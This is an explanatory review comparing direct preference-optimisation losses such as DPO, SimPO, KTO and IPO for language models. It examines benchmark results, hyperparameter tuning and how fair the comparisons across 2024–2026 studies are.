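Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in two setups. In the Base setups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a dataset of AI-written conversations, and then trained it on the existing pairs in UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they started from the developers' own instruction-tuned models and trained them on new pairs. Each model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small reward model, picked the best and worst.

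They searched four learning rates for every method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, along with the settings below. The last four columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. R-DPO is DPO with an added penalty on length.

| Method | Settings searched | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
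| DPO | 3 values of β | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 4 values of τ | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 3 values of β | 9.8 | 23.8 | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| KTO | 3 values of β | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 4 values of λ | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 3 of β × 4 of α | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 2 of β × 6 of γ | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

The CPO figure given here for Llama-3-Base comes from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The main table has 10.8 instead, apparently because three rows are out of order.

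SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. MT-Bench scores were close. On Mistral-Base, with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO, DPO and ORPO all scored 7.3, KTO 7.0 and CPO 6.8. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 6.2 and 7.5 points in the Base setups and 4.7 on Mistral-Instruct, but only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap. CPO scored highest on Mistral-Instruct, with 22.6% to SimPO's 21.0%. Its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

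This comparison was more careful than those in the earlier papers, and Meng and colleagues warn that poor tuning may have weakened earlier baselines. But the search was uneven, with 48 possible hyperparameter combinations for SimPO and 12 each for DPO, CPO and KTO. The highest learning rate was also only 10⁻⁶, the bottom of the range in which Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best, and both KTO weights were fixed at 1. R-DPO had as many combinations as SimPO and still scored lower, so a larger search cannot fully explain SimPO's lead.

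### What length normalisation explains

Meng and colleagues removed parts of the SimPO loss one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In July 2024 they also added these parts to DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
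| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

On Mistral-Base, adding length normalisation alone to DPO closed 5.9 points of its 6.4-point gap with SimPO, so dropping the reference model contributed little to the score in that setup. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's score by 5.1 points. Meng and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's original pairs have a strong length bias, while the regenerated pairs have chosen and rejected answers of similar length. That explains why length normalisation did not help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why the score fell. A poorly matched β might explain the drop, since normalised rewards need a much larger β.

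The experiments with γ also weaken the argument that SimPO works because its reward matches the metric that guides generation. Setting γ to 0 doesn't change that match, but it shrinks SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral-Base to 1.7 points. Raising γ improved the reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs throughout the range tested, but the win rate rose and then fell.

In July, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) published an independent comparison, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They objected to the habit of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline at default settings, and used about 86,000 GPU-hours on grid searches for DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preferences about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another dataset, and scored the answers with a reward model.

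At their best settings, DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO performed similarly. SimPO's average score was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and its answers were 23% shorter. Length-normalised DPO scored 0.3% higher than DPO, with answers 16% shorter. In direct comparisons, the best SimPO model beat the best DPO model 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. DPO fell further behind at less favourable settings, beating SimPO only 44.3% of the time when Ahrabian and colleagues compared runs at the 75th percentile of each search. On this evidence, SimPO's main advantage is that a short search is more likely to find a good model.

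### Better labels and the Gemma-2 result

SimPO's best-known result is a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, which Meng and colleagues reached in the summer of 2024 with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 51.1%, and labeled the pairs with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the PairRM they had used before. They also released a DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same data.

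| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 |
| + DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 |
| + SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 |

DPO alone accounted for 16.7 of the 21.3 points gained on AlpacaEval 2, and switching to SimPO added the other 4.6. The two losses were level on Arena-Hard. The 4.6-point difference may also be too high, because *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.4% for DPO and 72.4% for SimPO on the same dataset, a gap of 2 points. Real users did like the SimPO model, which rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena, the highest rank of any model under 10 billion parameters. However, Meng and colleagues did not enter the DPO version for comparison.

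Meng and colleagues did not train Gemma-2 on PairRM's labels, so it is unknown how much of its gain came from the reward model. They tried both reward models on Llama-3-Instruct, where switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO from 44.7% to 53.7%, although they also changed SimPO's β and γ. DPO with ArmoRM's labels therefore beat SimPO with PairRM's. With ArmoRM's labels, both losses had a raw win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO led only after the length correction, because its answers were about 11% shorter. They conclude that differences between losses shrink when the starting model and the data are good.

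### Chat scores against school maths

The gains in chat often came with losses elsewhere. GSM8K accuracy, in percent, shows the largest changes:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
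| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

SimPO lowered the GSM8K score in all four setups, by 5 to 18 points. DPO also lowered it in all four, though only slightly on Mistral-Instruct. CPO and ORPO, which keep an SFT term, preserved the score best overall. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

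The learning rate has a similar effect. After users complained about the released Llama-3 model, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates and tested it on GSM8K without example solutions in the prompt:

| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
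| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 |

The last 9-point gain in chat came with a loss of nearly 20 points in maths. Gemma-2 showed no such trade-off, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why.

### Why KTO led one comparison and trailed in another

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) ranked the methods very differently in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, starting from the pretrained model, an SFT model and the instruction-tuned model. On 13 benchmarks, they concluded that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods from all three starting points.

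The paper's results support a weaker claim. KTO had the best GSM8K score both after SFT (34.7%, against 30.6% for DPO) and without SFT (42.2%, against 36.0%). But when training started from the instruction-tuned model, IPO had the best MT-Bench score, 7.60 against 7.51 for both KTO and DPO, and CPO scored slightly higher than KTO on GSM8K. After SFT, DPO beat KTO by nearly four points on ARC, a set of science questions. The paper gives DPO's average over seven reasoning tests after SFT as 65.6, but the seven scores average 68.3, which reduces KTO's lead from 3.2 points to 0.5.

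Saeidi and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 8, β = 0.1 and one epoch, rather than tuning each method separately. The paper has no results from repeated seeds. Under those conditions, differences of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench's 80 questions mean little.

Most of the apparent conflict with Meng and colleagues comes from the choice of benchmarks. Saeidi and colleagues mainly used tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. Meng and colleagues ran six such tests in an appendix, where KTO also had the highest average on Mistral-Base, at 63.4 compared with 59.2 for DPO and 59.3 for SimPO. In the same setup, KTO trailed DPO when a judge compared chat answers. On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO in both papers when training started from Mistral's base model or an SFT version of it. The papers disagree about the instruction-tuned version, where KTO beat DPO by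 4.7 points in Saeidi and colleagues' tests but trailed it by 1.5 points in Meng and colleagues'.

Differences in benchmarks cannot fully explain why studies disagree, because KTO and DPO also changed places on AlpacaEval 2. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' Zephyr runs, KTO scored 12.5% and DPO 7.8%. With the same kind of SFT model and the same preference data, Meng and colleagues measured 13.1% for KTO and 15.1% for DPO with length control, or 9.1% and 12.5% without it. DPO scored higher in Meng and colleagues' runs under either scoring, which suggests that they tuned it better. They also trained KTO with the Adam optimiser, while Ethayarajh and colleagues used RMSProp. Saeidi and colleagues used batches of 8, which mean about 16 times as many updates per epoch as Meng and colleagues' batches of 128.

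KTO does not always win on maths, either. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made rejected versions of correct GSM8K solutions by replacing digits at random. On Falcon2-11B, DPO reached 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%, compared with 55.4% for SFT alone. Nearly every label in such data is right, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected DPO to win on clean data. UltraFeedback's AI-generated ratings are noisier, which may be one reason KTO did well there.

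### Training without a reference model

Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory use for SimPO, which has no reference model, than for an ordinary DPO implementation. The CPO paper's claim that the reference model doubles both had suggested larger savings.

The critics' main concern is what the reference model did for training. DPO's margin can be rearranged as

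$$\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] - \beta\,[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-probability under the reference model. The second term is a target that varies from pair to pair, and SimPO puts the constant γ in its place. In the worked pair, the reference model's average log-probability is −1.3 for both answers, so length-normalised DPO sets a target of zero, while SimPO with γ = 0.5 demands the same gap here as everywhere else. Ahrabian and colleagues argue that the varying target puts less pressure on pairs the reference model finds hard to separate, and so may protect against wrong labels.

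A constant margin also has to suit the dataset. Fan and colleagues call SimPO highly sensitive to β and γ, based on tests with Pythia-2.8B. With β = 2, on pairs whose answers were close in quality, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 3.2% at γ = 6. The collapse at γ = 6 looks less alarming given the ratio γ/β, which sets the target gap in average log-probability. The ratio there is 3, four times the top of the recommended range, and a gap that large would make a typical chosen token 20 times as probable as a rejected one. With β = 10, on pairs further apart in quality, the same three values of γ changed the win rate by little more than a percentage point. γ needs tuning, as the Mistral-Base ablation showed, but these tests don't show that SimPO is highly sensitive to it within the usual range. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026)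 describes one proposed remedy, α-DPO, as a blend of the DPO and SimPO losses. The blend brings back the reference model.

The other worry is that nothing in SimPO's loss stops the policy from drifting far from its starting point. Meng and colleagues concede that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. They argue that small learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of large models keep drift low in practice, and they measured a fairly small KL divergence on held-out chosen answers. Ahrabian and colleagues likewise found that, at the best settings, SimPO's divergence was 21% lower than DPO's, though length-normalised DPO's was lower still. The damaged Llama-3 model shows how much low drift depends on the learning rate. DPO's scores on GSM8K fell similarly, so a reference model does not guarantee protection.

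Çağatan and Akgün doubt that small learning rates are the whole reason, because one of SimPO's Llama-3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO. They suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin also keep the policy from drifting. To test training without a fixed dataset, they trained Pythia models on a summarisation task with online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new answers. They replaced the KL penalty with the entropy bonus. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the bonus over-optimised the reward and failed to beat the SFT model, even at low learning rates, while training with the KL penalty remained stable at a rate at least ten times higher. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's answers become less probable. However, the 1 and 6.9 billion parameter models trained stably with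 the bonus at a low rate, and each configuration had only one seed.

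## Comparisons with more equal tuning, 2025 and 2026

To try to compare losses fairly, researchers can either train with identical settings for every loss, such as β = 0.1, or search equally hard for each loss's best settings. Saeidi and colleagues used identical settings in 2024. This takes less compute but favours whichever loss happens to suit the chosen values. The larger comparisons of 2025 and 2026 include both designs.

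### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

β means different things in different losses, because DPO applies it to a sum over the whole answer and SimPO to a per-token average. In the worked pair, β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.3 under DPO but only 0.02 under SimPO, before subtracting γ. The values that work best therefore differ by orders of magnitude. When Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses on Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 1.0 for SimPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 0.003 for DPO.

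Even a single loss has no settings that work everywhere. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, varying the learning rate and β. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best of 16 settings beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. By the same conversion, SimPO's leads over DPO in Meng and colleagues' four setups come to roughly 30 to 75 Elo points. The models and judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but a poor choice of settings can clearly lose more points than SimPO gained over DPO.

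Good settings also transferred poorly between small and larger models, and between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine settings at every model size by their results on chat benchmarks. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three larger ones, but every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative. When they replaced their preference data, the Olmo project's Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with UltraFeedback, the best setting for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine.

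Validation loss was also a poor guide, since picking the setting with the lowest loss gave a result that was, on average, about halfway between the best and worst. Short runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the disagreement between sizes may be noise. But if DPO's best settings change this much with the model and data, copying each loss's published settings doesn't make a comparison fair either.

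### Eight losses, each with its own search

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. Four of their losses are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four are pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT).

ORPO normally does its preference training during SFT, so they first checked what happens when SFT becomes a separate stage. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on UltraFeedback:

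| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, as published | 14.8 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Adding a stage helped only when the preference stage also dropped the SFT term. This may partly explain why ORPO did badly in Ethayarajh and colleagues' Zephyr comparison, which started it from an SFT model.

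Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied ORPO's log odds ratio by a parameter β, which added about 3.5 points in their main setup. After these changes, the loss is close to SimPO with γ = 0 and odds in place of probabilities, so its results are evidence about the odds ratio, not about ORPO as published.

The main comparison used SFT on UltraChat, followed by training with each loss on UltraFeedback. The table shows each loss at its best settings, with IPO's τ listed as β.

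| Loss | Type | Best β, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 8B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.003 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 0.001 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 1.0 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO, modified | Pairwise | 0.5 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.003 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
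| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.1 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

At 8B, the four pairwise losses finished within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 points in Meng and colleagues' four setups. IPO, which trailed DPO in all four of those setups, scored slightly higher than DPO here.

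The search was still not quite equal. At 8B, SimPO was given a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, so its result may be too low. The pairwise losses also still differed on some benchmarks after tuning. On Mistral 7B, where the search for SimPO also covered γ, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, although IPO was ahead on AlpacaEval 2.

The losses ranked differently on mathematics. On six benchmarks with checkable answers, DPO had the highest average of the eight losses, at 30.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 32.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. SimPO was the weakest pairwise loss at both sizes, with 28.9% and 31.5%. Every loss improved on SFT by at least 6 points, while the best and worst losses were only about 2 points apart.

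### Pairwise against pointwise losses

The clearest division at 8B is between pairwise and pointwise losses. On average, the pairwise group led by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference on every chat metric, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce. At 3B, the pairwise group led by only 0.5 and 1.4 points.

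The test treats each loss as one observation, and the two groups could differ in other ways. Matched versions of the same loss are better evidence. ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but scores each answer separately, and it trailed the modified ORPO by 7.4 points at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other losses. The pairwise version did better in all four maths comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

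They trace the difference to how the losses respond when the scores of both answers rise together. In the worked pair, the DPO rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. Adding 3 to both leaves the gap unchanged, so the DPO loss stays at 0.554. The pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, which has the same form as ASFT's, rises from 1.24 to 2.99. A pointwise loss therefore also trains the model not to score all the answers to a prompt too high or too low, even though this doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

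Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this extra task uses up some of the model's capacity. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it lacks the capacity for the extra correction, so pointwise losses fall behind mainly at intermediate difficulty. To test this, they trained tiny neural networks to rank artificial answers and shifted both scores upward on half of the prompts. Pointwise losses fell behind most clearly in networks with three hidden units and caught up in networks with more than four. Without the shift, all the losses did equally well. These results fit the explanation, but without a separate measure of difficulty, almost any pattern across model sizes would fit it.

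KTO is also pointwise, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test it or CPO. The most similar method to KTO that they tested is APO-Zero, whose loss is the same as KTO's, up to a constant, when KTO's weights are equal and its reference point $z_0$ is fixed at zero. APO-Zero trailed DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. KTO might score differently because its reference point moves. The comparison also used only paired data, and KTO's main attraction is that it works without pairs.

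### Length-normalised DPO and the cost of a search

In the comparison that Ahrabian and colleagues published at the NAACL conference in 2025, DPO was about level with SimPO at the best settings but fell behind at less favourable ones. The third loss they tested, length-normalised DPO, divides each log-ratio by the answer's number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\Delta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\Delta(y_l)\right)\right]$$

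In the example pair, the log-ratios of 2 and −1 become 0.1 and −0.1 per token. With β = 2, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is about 0.513. Training still requires the reference model and the extra compute to run it.

Over the whole search, SimPO and length-normalised DPO did better on average than DPO, and many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model.

Part of that difference may come from the search. DPO's β values spanned a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with a factor of 3.5 for length-normalised DPO and 2.5 for SimPO. A wider range is likely to contain more bad settings. DPO's range may also have been too high. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β on UltraFeedback was between 0.003 and 0.01, and Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall results on Dolci-Instruct-DPO at 0.01, the lowest value in their shared grid. However, Ahrabian and colleagues did extend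 each range until the results levelled off or became erratic.

They suggest using length-normalised DPO rather than SimPO when drift from the SFT model could damage other abilities. They did not test this advice on other benchmarks, and they used only one language model in the study.

### An equal budget on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave seventeen training methods the same search budget of three settings with three values each. In more than 3,500 runs, they trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless replies. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

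| Method | Summaries: wins over SFT (%) | Helpful and harmless replies: wins over SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |

DPO was competitive with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, and beat KTO by 10 to 12 points. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistent top performers, but on the second task it barely beat the SFT model.

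The DPO in this comparison collected new preferences during training, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. On every task, DPO did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so the search may have missed its best settings even with an equal tuning budget. The comparison leaves out SimPO, ORPO and CPO.

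### Twenty losses, and a SimPO setting far out of range

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) prioritized comparing many losses over tuning each one. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs made from their own answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested them on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared 20 losses with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 11.5 points lower.

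Li reports using each method's published defaults for the 20 losses. But the paper's appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, and that β is a twentieth of the lowest value Meng and colleagues recommend. The appendix settings clearly apply to another part of the study, where a separate SimPO run at 1.5B scored 38.7%, almost the same as the 38.2% in the 20-loss comparison. This suggests that both runs used β = 0.1.

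These values set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability, whereas the recommended settings put it below 1. To reach a gap of 5, a typical token in the chosen answer would have to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Training almost never gets there, so the loss hardly distinguishes good rankings from bad ones. A pair with a gap of +1 gets 93% of the weight of a pair with a gap of −1. At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, it would get about 20%. The 11.5-point deficit was therefore measured at a bad setting and doesn't show how SimPO performs at its best.

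The absence of a significant winner is also weaker evidence than it seems. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO (p = 0.013), but Li applied a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. The correction reduces false discoveries, but with only five seeds it also makes real differences easy to miss. Li puts the chance of detecting a one-point difference at 80%. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and even without the correction, detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations (about 1.8 points) that reliably takes about 26 runs per loss. ORPO scored 53.9%, close to plain SFT's 54.4%, so its SFT term may account for its lead over DPO.

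A software bug further weakens the tests. The code shuffled the training data in the same order whatever the seed, and 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Identical models should get identical scores when they always pick the most likely token, yet the scores vary between runs for every loss function. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The 7B results still come from the original runs, so each figure effectively comes from one run. The last two columns show how the 7B results depend on whether the grader requires the expected answer format.

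| Method | 1.5B, after the fix (%) | 7B, strict format (%) | 7B, flexible format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li emphasises SimPO's rise from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B amounts to 26 of 1,319 problems, and with flexible grading DPO leads by 4 points. The results show that a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one, but they don't establish that SimPO is the better loss at 7B.

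In the corrected 1.5B runs, all three IPO models scored higher than all three DPO models, by about 3 points on average. Li estimates the effect of the loss at about one point, which looks too low for this test. But the gaps were small on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the five methods tested at 1.5B scored within 0.6 points of each other, even with SimPO included.

### DPO in open recipes

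Open training recipes have continued to use DPO. Mahadik and colleagues cite Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 as recipes whose developers tuned the learning rate and β for their own model and data. The Olmo team released Dolci-Instruct-DPO in 2025.

Lambert attributes DPO's appeal to its simplicity. In Lambert's account, modern post-training involves many rounds of feedback and optimisation, in which DPO is one of several interchangeable optimisers. Excitement has moved from DPO variants in 2024 to reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.
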